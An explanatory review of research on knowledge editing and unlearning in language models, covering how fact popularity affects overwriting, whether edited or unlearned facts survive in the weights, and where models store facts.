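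Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, controlled better for what the model knew by keeping only edits that had worked and test questions the model could answer beforehand. They compared randomly chosen subjects with popular ones, whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

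Cohen and colleagues asked about facts that follow logically from an edit. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, that person should also have Prince as a sibling. After ROME edits to LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on such questions was 54.3% for random subjects and 22.0% for popular ones. When the researchers put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, accuracy was 71.1% and 57.2%. Accuracy was lower for popular subjects in both cases, so the editing method is not the only cause. The researchers suggest that an edit to a popular subject has more consequences for the model to work out. However, models preserved other correct answers, such as the siblings Prince already had, better for popular subjects than for random ones.

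A fact's position in a hierarchy may also affect how hard it is to overwrite. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports that the most specific facts, which have no others beneath them, are the easiest to edit reliably. With 10,000 training examples in biology, editing accuracy was 40.5% for the most specific facts and 20.3% for the most general. With a single example, the gap was smaller, at 42.1% and 35.2%. A fact's position reflects how many other facts depend on it, which is different from how often the model saw it.

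### Contradicting a fact in the prompt

Page views and database links indirectly measure how often a model saw a fact. *LMEnt* counts co-occurrence in the training data itself and tests how it affects how likely a model is to accept a false statement in its prompt.

Researchers tested checkpoints of a model with 1 billion weights on questions that at least one checkpoint had answered correctly. For each question, they chose up to 50 false answers of the right type that had appeared with the subject somewhere in the training data. They put a false statement before the question, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and counted a success if the model continued with the false answer, in this case "Rome".

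How often the subject and the original answer had appeared together mattered most. The model accepted a false answer more readily if the original pair had appeared together in 1 to 10 training steps than if it had appeared in at least 100. The model also accepted a false answer more readily if that answer had rarely appeared with the subject. When the two have often appeared together, as Rome and France might, the model may already link them in some other way, and that link may compete with the new claim. The experiment does not test this explanation.

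The resistance developed during training. After 10,000 steps, the model accepted 58% to 78% of the false answers, depending on the co-occurrence group. After about one pass through the data, it resisted them wherever the subject had a strong link to either answer. Where both links were weak, acceptance fell, partly recovered midway through training, and fell again at the end.

Facts were also easier to override when the model had switched more often between right and wrong answers during training. The researchers counted these switches across six checkpoints, starting a third of the way through training, and excluded facts with none. In a logistic regression predicting successful overrides, this measure had a coefficient of 0.54. If the regression used the plain count of switches, each additional switch multiplied the odds of a successful override by about 1.7.

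Some of this apparent flexibility may arise because the model had already forgotten the fact, leaving no old answer to overwrite. A checkpoint could be tested on a fact it had forgotten, as long as another checkpoint had once answered correctly. Rare and fluctuating facts are the most likely to have been forgotten.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also found that prompts sway a model less about entities that appear more often in its training data, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23 for open questions. Both experiments tested resistance to a prompt and left the weights unchanged.

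### Unlearning frequent facts

Unlearning changes a model's weights by training it to stop giving an answer, usually without teaching it a new one. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts seen more often are harder to unlearn. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 10,000 people, with ten times as many biographies for one sixth of the people as for the rest. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on new questions about both groups, so the groups were nearly equal before unlearning.

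The researchers then used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the correct answer. To limit side effects, they continued ordinary training on questions about other people. In the smallest model, scores on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers asked the model to complete a biography, it kept about 20 points more of its accuracy for the frequent people than for the less frequent ones. Larger models showed the same effect of frequency. They also kept more of the biographies even as they stopped answering the questions, so a test using only questions would have missed much of the remaining knowledge.

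A second unlearning method, which penalizes unwanted answers in a different way, gave similar results. But models trained to reply "I don't know" still completed biographies with at least 98% accuracy for both groups, apparently because they had only memorized a new reply to the questions.

This experiment is good evidence that more exposure makes a fact harder to remove, but it does not isolate the effect of repetition. Krishnan and colleagues chose new templates for each extra biography, so the people who appeared more often were also described in more varied wording.

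They then tested real facts in OLMo-7B, including capitals and book authors. They counted how often each subject and its answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the model's pretraining data. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, compared with about 44,000 times for Aruba and Oranjestad. When unlearning harmed the model's other abilities by the same amount, it usually reduced accuracy less on frequent facts than on rare ones. Even when the model stopped giving the answer to a frequent fact, it still rated that answer as true with almost its original confidence.

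Pretraining facts also seem harder to unlearn than facts learned later. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) finds that, in models that process both images and text, fine-tuned knowledge is lost much more quickly than pretraining knowledge. The paper notes that invented facts added by fine-tuning are often fairly isolated from the rest of what a model knows. The difference may therefore reflect how connected a fact is to others, as well as how often the model saw it.

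### A worked example with two answers

A simple calculation shows how greater confidence could make an answer harder to replace. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, an old one and a new one, and gives the old one a probability p. The log-odds of the old answer are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The old answer is more likely than the new one when the log-odds are positive, and less likely when they are negative. If the old answer has a probability of 0.99, the log-odds are 4.6; if it has a probability of 0.60, they are 0.4. If each update lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the new answer becomes more likely after ten updates in the first case but after only one in the second. After five updates, the old answer in the first case still has a probability of about 0.89.

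In practice, updates are larger when the model is confidently wrong, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the old answer's log-odds equals p, the old answer's probability. If each update lowers the log-odds by 0.5 × p, the strong answer takes eleven updates to overturn and the weak one takes two. The ratio is then about five and a half, down from ten when all updates are the same size.

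The calculation also assumes that a single prompt represents everything the model knows about a fact. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model may either store a fact directly or reconstruct it from related facts. For example, it might infer that Paris is the capital of France because the French president lives in the Élysée Palace and the palace is in Paris. In the paper's formula, such a chain is only as strong as its weakest fact, and removing the target fact requires breaking every chain that supports it. Facts seen often probably have more of these chains, which would help explain why edits to them succeed on one prompt and fail on others.

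Starting confidence alone does not determine durability, since Wen and Zhang's edits were confident but short-lived. Repetition during pretraining might therefore protect a fact both by raising its log-odds and by reducing how much each later update changes them.

### When popular facts are easier to lose

The evidence so far concerns attempts to replace or remove a particular fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied how learning a replacement affects a model's other facts. They found that facts with popular answers are more vulnerable, which seems to contradict the idea that popularity protects a fact.

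FACTPROP is a graph of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, in which two facts are linked if they share an entity. A fact's popularity is the number of facts in the graph with the same answer. A fact whose answer is "United States" is therefore very popular, even if its subject is an obscure company.

For each update, the researchers used LoRA to teach a model one false replacement, such as Lyon as the capital of France. The training data contained 150 questions and answers about the new fact and 500 about other things, to limit side effects. The researchers then repeated, word for word, questions that the model had answered correctly before the update, about facts one to five links away from the changed one. They call the share of these answers that became wrong the flip rate.

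The flip rate averaged 21% for Gemma-4-31B and between 34% and 52% for three Qwen models, which is a large loss from teaching a model one new fact. In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare answers, whether the updated fact was popular or rare.

Shared internal representations are a more likely cause of most of these errors than similar names. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) estimates that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" affects "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, because many of the representations involved are not specific to France. The flip rate did rise to about 64% when the names of the updated and tested entities were almost identical, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total, too few to explain most of the errors.

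Zhang and colleagues also conclude that updates to popular facts spread more errors than updates to rare ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern was clear in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the other models. Even in Qwen3.5-9B, a later set of 30 updates showed the reverse, with average flip rates of 80.5% after updates to popular facts and 85.1% after updates to rare ones. Rare facts have few immediate neighbors, so the results one link away are unreliable. Excluding those results lowers the averages to about 78% and 81%, but the rate is still higher for rare facts.

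It is also unclear how much of the damage spread from fact to fact. In that later set, the flip rate was still 74.6% five links from the update, and many facts that far away have little to do with it. When the researchers trained the same model on 100 CounterFact updates at once, it lost 89.9% of a set of known facts that shared no entities with the updates. At least in that test, much of the damage must have been general.

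### What each experiment means by popular

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they use different measures of popularity and test different kinds of durability:

| Experiment | What makes a fact popular or frequent | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Subject's page views or graph links, or paths between subject and answer | Replaced the fact by editing | New answer failed more often under new wording |
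| Cohen and colleagues | Subject's page views | Replaced the fact by editing or in the prompt | Model drew fewer correct conclusions from it |
| *LMEnt* | Co-occurrence of subject and answer | Contradicted the fact in the prompt | Model kept its old answer more often |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Number of biographies, or co-occurrence of subject and answer | Trained the model to unlearn the fact | More of the fact remained |
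| Zhang and colleagues | Number of facts with the same answer | Trained the model on a different fact | Model lost the fact more often |

The FACTPROP experiment measures retention, while the others mainly measure resistance to overwriting. The paper states that popular facts are more likely to change under a direct update, but its evidence comes from facts one to five links away from the update, not from the updated facts. A fact that shares representations with many others could be both hard to replace and easy to damage.

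The popularity of an answer is also a poor measure of how often a model saw a particular fact. Across about 36,000 entities, the number of facts with a given answer had a rank correlation of 0.31 with how often the answer's name appeared in a sample of Wikipedia, and 0.24 with page views. ESPN and Dell Technologies were each the answer to at least 15 facts but appeared only once in that sample. Even counting the answer's name would not show how often it appeared with a particular subject, which co-occurrence measures.

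Some of the fragile facts may have been lucky guesses. Suppose a model has stored nothing about a small company and answers "United States" when asked where the company is based, because that is the most common answer to such questions. If that answer is correct, the experiment counts it as a known fact. Fine-tuning may then change the model's default answer to another country, and the answer becomes wrong although the model never stored the fact. Guesses are more likely to be right when the correct answer is common, so this would make facts with common answers look fragile.

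This explanation is only an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not distinguish guesses from stored facts. Models do seem to rely on default answers, though. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that when fine-tuning erases an edit, the model often gives a common answer of the same type instead of its original answer. This tendency could also count against the explanation, because if a damaged model falls back on common answers, some facts with those answers should survive as correct guesses.

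Testing each fact in several wordings would help settle this. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) collects examples of guesswork by choosing less popular subjects and keeping answers that appear among a model's top three predictions for only one wording of the prompt. The FACTPROP experiment used a single wording for each fact, so a change of wording could not cause a flip, but answers that depended on the wording could not be identified either. Comparing facts that have the same relation and similar co-occurrence, but differ in how popular their answers are, would show whether a popular answer adds risk by itself.

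### Protecting popular facts during an update

Zhang and colleagues used their finding to design PopAnchor, a method that tries to keep a model's answers to a small set of popular facts unchanged while it learns something new. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = loss on the new facts + 0.1 × sum of D(original model, updated model) over the anchor prompts

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every possible answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. This method preserves the model's original probabilities, including its uncertainty, whereas ordinary replay trains it on the correct answers again.

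The researchers compared 100 popular anchors with equal numbers of random and rare ones. In some tests they also tried anchors whose questions resembled the updates. The table shows the percentage of known facts that each model lost:

| Updates | Model | No anchors | Popular | Random | Rare | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTPROP, one at a time | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 71.6 | not tested |
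| CounterFact, 100 at once | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 |
| CounterFact, 100 at once | Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 55.7 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 |
| MQuAKE-CF, 100 at once | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| MQuAKE-CF, 100 at once | Gemma-4-31B | 9.3 | 6.2 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 |

Popular anchors gave the best result in every row, but the models still lost more than half of the tested facts in three of the five rows. The advantage over other anchors varied widely. In the last row, random anchors nearly quadrupled the loss, although a penalty for changing answers should normally reduce it. Each of these benchmarks had only one batch of updates, so some of the differences between types of anchor may be due to chance.

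In the CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF tests, the test facts shared no entities with the anchors, so the anchors did not just give the models practice on the tested answers. They probably limited a broader change in how the models answered questions. In the FACTPROP test, as few as five popular anchors reduced the damage, so the method adds little work to an update, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

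## Whether the original answer survives being overwritten

An edited model can give its new answer and then return to the old one later in the same conversation. Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to give Llama-2-7B-chat 50 false facts, including that Richard Dawkins wrote the novel *Misery*. All the edits worked at first. GPT-4 then played a user who chatted with the model about related topics for up to five turns, and human annotators read the conversations. The model reverted to its original answer in 38% of them, and in another 22% it rejected the new answer without returning to the old one.

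These conversations were harder than ordinary chat because the researchers told GPT-4 to look for signs of confusion about the edit and to finish by asking about the fact again. The example in its instructions ended with a question about whether Michael Jordan played basketball or baseball, which gave the edited model both the old answer and the new one. A model that had become unsure of an edit could pick the old answer from such a question without recalling it.

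### What brings the original answer back

In their tests of single CounterFact edits, Ma and colleagues also counted how often the model's output contained each answer:

| Prompt | ROME: new answer | ROME: original answer | MEMIT: new answer | MEMIT: original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 74.7% | 2.2% | 78.2% | 2.0% |
| Original wording, after a profile of the subject | 55.7% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
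| Pronoun in place of the subject's name, after the profile | 21.3% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 27.3% |
| User doubts the new answer | 16.9% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 33.9% |

When rewording alone made an edit fail, the model usually gave neither the new answer nor the original. Related context brought the original back much more often. The researchers had removed the original answer from this context, a Wikipedia profile of about 300 words, so the model could not copy it. The model could still have guessed some answers, since a profile of an actress from Paris suggests that her native language is French.

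The figures for doubt are harder to interpret because they seem to average two prompts. One only told the model its answer was wrong, while the other supplied the original answer and invited the model to agree. No editing method in the paper had a reversion rate above 50% on this test. We would expect this if the second prompt usually brought back the original answer and the first rarely did, so the figures may mostly measure the model's tendency to agree with the user.

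Words associated with the original answer can weaken an edit even when the answer itself isn't mentioned. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi et al., 2025) describes an edit that changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. When a question about the iPhone came first, the model went back to Apple. In a larger test, MEMIT edits succeeded 90.9% of the time with no added context. The rate fell to 72.7% after a sentence containing a rare word linked to the original answer, but only to 88.0% when the rare word was linked to the new answer. The drop therefore depends on what the added text is about, not just on its presence.

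### Suppression and erasure

An overwritten answer is suppressed if the weights still contain it but the model no longer gives it, and erased if the weights no longer contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure precisely. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If a procedure really erases the answer, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

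I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, U for the procedure and Y for the original answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much information the final weights contain about the original answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

The way ROME works makes suppression likely. It leaves the original weight matrix W in place and adds a change ΔW to it, so the edited layer computes

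output = Wk + ΔWk

where k is the pattern of activations that the subject's name produces in that layer. ROME chooses ΔW so that the second term is large for the edited subject and small for others. If a different context or a pronoun changes k enough, the second term shrinks and the original output Wk comes through again.

This alone does not prove that the original answer is recoverable, because the edited model contains only the sum of the two matrices. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It describes a method that breaks the edited matrix into components and removes the strongest, where the edit is concentrated. The method restores the model's original outputs with high accuracy without access to the original weights, any part of the edit, or the original answer, so the answer must come from what remains in the model.

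### One mask for thousands of edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in an edited layer. A one leaves the weight as it is and a zero switches it off, so the mask cannot restore a weight to its value before the edit.

For ROME, the researchers made 3,000 separate edits and trained a single mask to reverse all of them. The loss has three terms:

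loss = β · D(original model, masked model) + max(0, share of weights switched off − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log P(original answer) − log P(new answer)])

The first term keeps the masked model's output probabilities close to those of the unedited model. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. The second term penalizes the mask for switching off more than 10% of the weights. The third penalizes it until the original answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one, a difference of 3 in log-probability.

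Holmov and colleagues then tested the mask on edits it had not seen. For MEMIT, they trained a mask on 1,000 edits and applied it to only one of the edited layers. The results on unseen edits were:

| Editing method | Model | Weights switched off | Original answer more likely than new one | Same top output as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
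| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases.

### What the controls rule out

The mask is trained to favor the original answer, and with millions of entries it could in effect memorize thousands of answers. Success on the training edits would therefore prove little. But the mask could not have memorized the answers to unseen edits, so the model must still contain whatever links those subjects to their original answers.

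The mask could still have learned a general preference for certain answers, because the 1,700 ROME test facts had only 204 different original answers. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the mask on edits involving ten kinds of relation absent from the training data. The mask made the original answer more likely than the new one for 77% of these edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

Edits were also reversed without any training toward the original answers. Switching off the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most made the original answer more likely than the new one in over 90% of cases.

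As another control, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) applied masks of this kind to unedited models in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. In GPT-2 XL, the share of correct answers fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on which editing method the mask came from. In two larger models, it fell slightly or stayed about the same. The masks therefore do not improve factual recall in general, which makes it more likely that they work by undoing the edit.

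However, preferring the original answer to the new one is a weaker result than producing it. If a mask only disabled an edit and the model knew nothing about the subject, the model might still prefer the original answer in about half of the comparisons by chance. Even without edits, Llama-2 preferred the true answer for only about 85% of CounterFact facts in Ma and colleagues' test. A rate of 82% is therefore close to full recovery, while 59% is not far above chance.

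Matching the unedited model's top output is a stricter test, but that output may not have been the original answer. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so its most likely next word must often have been something else. In those cases, a match shows that the mask restored the model's behavior, but not that a fact survived. A better test would include only facts the model had answered correctly before the edit, and count how many it answered correctly again.

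### How an edit may block the original answer

Holmov and colleagues suggest that edits work by drawing too much attention to the new answer. They measured how much each layer contributed to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution to 35 times its normal size. Later attention layers then added strongly to the new answer's score, while later MLP layers behaved much as they had for the original fact. In LLaMA-3.2, the surge in attention came later, around layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these surges in both models and left most of the MLP contributions unchanged.

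On this account, the original fact remains in the MLP layers and the new answer outcompetes it. The measurements fit this account, but they do not show that the surge in attention blocks the original answer. The mask also changes the edited layer, so the lower attention could be a side effect.

The researchers also kept the mask active while they made new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the weights the mask switches off. That may be too strong, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded. The mask also switches off a tenth of the weights in the layer ROME has to change, which might make any edit harder. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from that.

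### Recovering the original answer through the prompt

If an edit only suppresses the original answer, the right prompt should bring it back without changing the weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put one of three texts before the prompt whose answer had been edited: a short Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, or a question that contained it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?". With the Wikipedia summary, LLaMA3-8B reverted to the original answer for 55.0% of ROME edits and 72.5% of AlphaEdit edits.

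These rates don't show how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method had already reverted. All three texts also name or describe the original answer, so the model may simply have repeated what was in the text.

The same problem affects their explanation. They found attention heads in later layers that carried the original answer to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Switching these heads off in LLaMA3-8B lowered the original answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% for ROME edits. The heads contribute to reversion, but they could be copying the answer from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights. A prompt that named an unrelated wrong answer would help distinguish these possibilities.

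Xie and colleagues measured both whether the model produced the original answer and whether it preferred that answer to the new one. The two rates were usually close on CounterFact but could be far apart on zsRE. For example, after AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B, when the question contained the original answer, the model preferred that answer in 58.2% of cases but produced it in only 23.1%.

Baser and colleagues tested whether they could recover the original answers without supplying them. Their method, MEMENTO, trains a sequence of 16 artificial input vectors to bring back the original answers to 1,000 edited facts. They then placed the same sequence in front of prompts about 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top output matched the unedited model's 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a prefix of ordinary text tokens. All five methods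 share MEMIT's basic calculations, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of editing.

The prefix also improved answers in unedited models. Their average accuracy, as judged by another language model, rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. Part of the prefix's effect must therefore be to help the model recall facts or state them directly, rather than to undo an edit. The masks did not have this benefit, so they are better evidence about editing itself.

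MEMENTO's effect on the layers edited by MEMIT fits the formula above. The prefix changed k and reduced the size of the edit's contribution, ΔWk, by 64% to 87%. But the reduction was similar for facts the method recovered and facts it did not. Weakening the edit is therefore not enough to bring back the original answer, and Baser and colleagues say they have not established what causes the recovery.

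### Why a lost edit seldom restores the original

When later training erases an edit, the model usually gives a related wrong answer instead of the original one, which we might expect to return if it had survived the edit. In Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile example, "Intel" replaced the edited answer "Apple", and the original answer, "Microsoft", did not return to the top three.

One likely reason is that an edit can lower the probability of the original answer as well as raise that of the new one. The edit left "Apple" with a probability of 0.992 and all other words with a total of 0.008. If it had only raised "Apple", the other words would have kept their proportions, and "Microsoft", which began at 0.258, would have had at least 0.002. It had less than 0.001, so the edit also lowered "Microsoft" relative to the other words.

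Later training may wear away the boost to the new answer faster than the penalty on the old one. The scores in this example are invented, and the model gives the answer with the highest score:

| | Microsoft | Intel | Apple | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5 | 4 | 3 | Microsoft |
| After the edit | 2 | 4 | 9 | Apple |
| After later training | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | Intel |
| Edit switched off by a mask | 5 | 4 | 3 | Microsoft |

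A mask is trained to remove both effects of the edit, while ordinary training is not designed to do this. In the third row, whether the edit counts as reversed also depends on the measure. "Microsoft" is again more likely than "Apple", so the edit would count as reversed under Holmov and colleagues' first measure, even though the model answers "Intel".

Later training could also damage the original fact, as it damages some unedited pretraining facts. To test this, researchers could edit a model, train it on unrelated material until the edit disappears, and then apply a mask or a MEMENTO prefix. If the original answer returned, later training would have left that answer intact.

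### Fine-tuning on a false answer

These results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer and teach the new answer in many wordings. Changing a small set of weights may therefore not be enough to reverse it. LoRA is an intermediate case because its added weights usually span many layers, but removing them restores the original model exactly.

Two of the papers on editing also test a simple form of fine-tuning. In one, Ma and colleagues trained one layer of Llama-2 for 25 steps on each new answer. When a profile of the subject came before the question, the model returned to its original answer for 11.4% of these facts, compared with 26.3% for ROME and 14.5% for MEMIT. When a pronoun replaced the subject's name, the rate was 12.2%, far below both editing methods. But fine-tuned facts reverted more often than edited ones when the question was simply reworded, at 7.2%,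 and when a user expressed doubt, the original answer returned in 42.7% of cases. Compared with editing, fine-tuning therefore makes a new answer less sensitive to context but no more resistant to a user who disputes it.

Xie and colleagues' results for fine-tuning are mixed. On CounterFact, fine-tuned facts in LLaMA3-8B reverted in 29% to 49% of cases, compared with 38% to 62% for ROME. That comparison is biased toward fine-tuning because the researchers chose cases partly because ROME had failed on them. On zsRE, fine-tuned facts reverted in 68% to 89% of cases, compared with 33% to 53% for ROME, but about a quarter of the fine-tuned facts had never taken hold.

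Deeb and Roger ran the most direct test of whether fine-tuning on wrong answers erases the right ones. They took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3 8B could answer, turned each wrong option into a statement, and trained the model on those statements, limiting the training so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Then they retrained the model on the correct answers to 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help with the rest. One set asked for the years of unrelated 20th-century events.

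Retraining brought accuracy on the other questions back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. The model had not seen the correct answers to those questions again, so most of the answers must have survived in its weights. Two other unlearning methods, including one based on gradient ascent, gave the same result.

This is good evidence for suppression, but it doesn't quite test replacing one answer with another. The model saw several conflicting wrong answers to each question, and its accuracy fell less than with the other methods, so the original answers were never fully replaced. Guessing also contributes to accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A closer test would teach the model one consistent false answer in many wordings until it reliably gave that answer, then retrain it on the true answers to other questions.

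Deeb and Roger also tried to remove invented birth years that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more thorough on such facts than on pretraining facts, so pretraining facts may be harder to erase. But the invented birth years also had no related knowledge to support them, so the difference need not come from when the model learned the facts. O'Neill and colleagues found that late-learned facts can also leave traces after a model can no longer recall them.

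## Where the two kinds of fact are stored

An edited fact might fade faster than a pretraining fact because it occupies only a few weights, while the pretraining fact occupies many. ROME does confine an edited fact to a few weights, since it changes only one layer. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so researchers need experiments to find out where it stores a new fact.

### How a model recalls a fact

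A language model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of a prompt, and the attention and MLP parts of every layer add to this vector. The model computes its answer from the last token's final vector.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed this process in GPT-2 and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

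1. In the early layers, MLPs enrich the vector of the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token extracts the matching answer, "Apple", from the enriched subject.

To test the first step, they looked at the 50 vocabulary tokens that scored highest for the subject's vector. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the average of the subject's input vectors, before any layer had added to them, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

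To test the other steps, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt in a few neighboring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They observed the extraction step in about 70% of predictions, so the account does not cover every fact.

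Attention layers also seem to store some facts themselves. Geva and colleagues found that the weights of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, often encoded links between subjects and answers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides these heads into three types. Some respond to the subject and retrieve several of its attributes, including irrelevant ones. Others respond to the relation but do not favor the correct answer, and a third type responds to both. The model adds up their contributions, so even a pretraining fact that it recalls easily may not be stored in a single place.

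### Causal tracing

The best-known method for locating facts is causal tracing, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
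3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that vector is the probability it restores:

effect = P(answer with noise and one clean vector) − P(answer with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the MLPs' contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, as in Geva and colleagues' third step.

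Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts about a subject, and that any one of these layers could hold any fact. To test this, they designed ROME, which treats part of an MLP as a lookup table in which the activation pattern for a subject retrieves the information that the layer adds. After an edit, the layer also adds the difference between the new and old information, scaled by how closely the current pattern matches the edited subject's. The success of these edits shows that one layer can hold a new answer, but training that can change every weight might store it elsewhere.

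### Tracing does not show where to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT usually edit. For some facts, the strongest tracing effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

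The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

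Those percentages make the contrast look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation must come from failures in that layer, leaving little variation in the other layers for tracing to explain. However, they got the same result for paraphrased prompts, other editing methods, and related tasks such as erasing a fact. Across these tasks and methods, layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

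They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has gathered in other layers. This fits the evidence that the original answer often survives an edit. It also means that a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored.

### Grafting new facts into the original model

For facts learned in fine-tuning, researchers can compare the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) combine the two sets of weights while the model reads a prompt, choosing at each token whether a component uses its original or its fine-tuned weights. If the combined model outputs the new fact, the fine-tuned weights they chose must be enough to produce it.

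They fine-tuned four models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights, for ten epochs on facts about 1,000 invented films. Each film appeared in five short articles and five question-style examples. The main test used prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely tokens.

When the model used fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, it did nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned model. When it used them everywhere except those two places, accuracy was close to zero. In some cases, using them at either place alone was enough. At the name, fine-tuned weights can add information about the co-star to the actor's vector, which the original weights can then extract. At the last token, they can retrieve the co-star even when the original weights have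 processed the name.

Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to find which components did this at the last token. They trained one model on sentences that always named the first actor before the second, and another on sentences in both orders. Both models learned the type of sentence, but only the second learned the reversed facts. In Gemma and Llama, transferring the MLPs and the attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the second model's performance. Transferring the other attention weights made little difference, so they had probably learned the form of the task rather than the facts.

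The pattern was similar when the researchers used real films with shuffled casts, a setup they describe as overwriting existing facts. However, an actor has many co-stars, so a new one does not have to displace an old one as a new capital of France would. The test prompt also did not name the film. The result is therefore weak evidence about replacing a fact that has only one correct answer.

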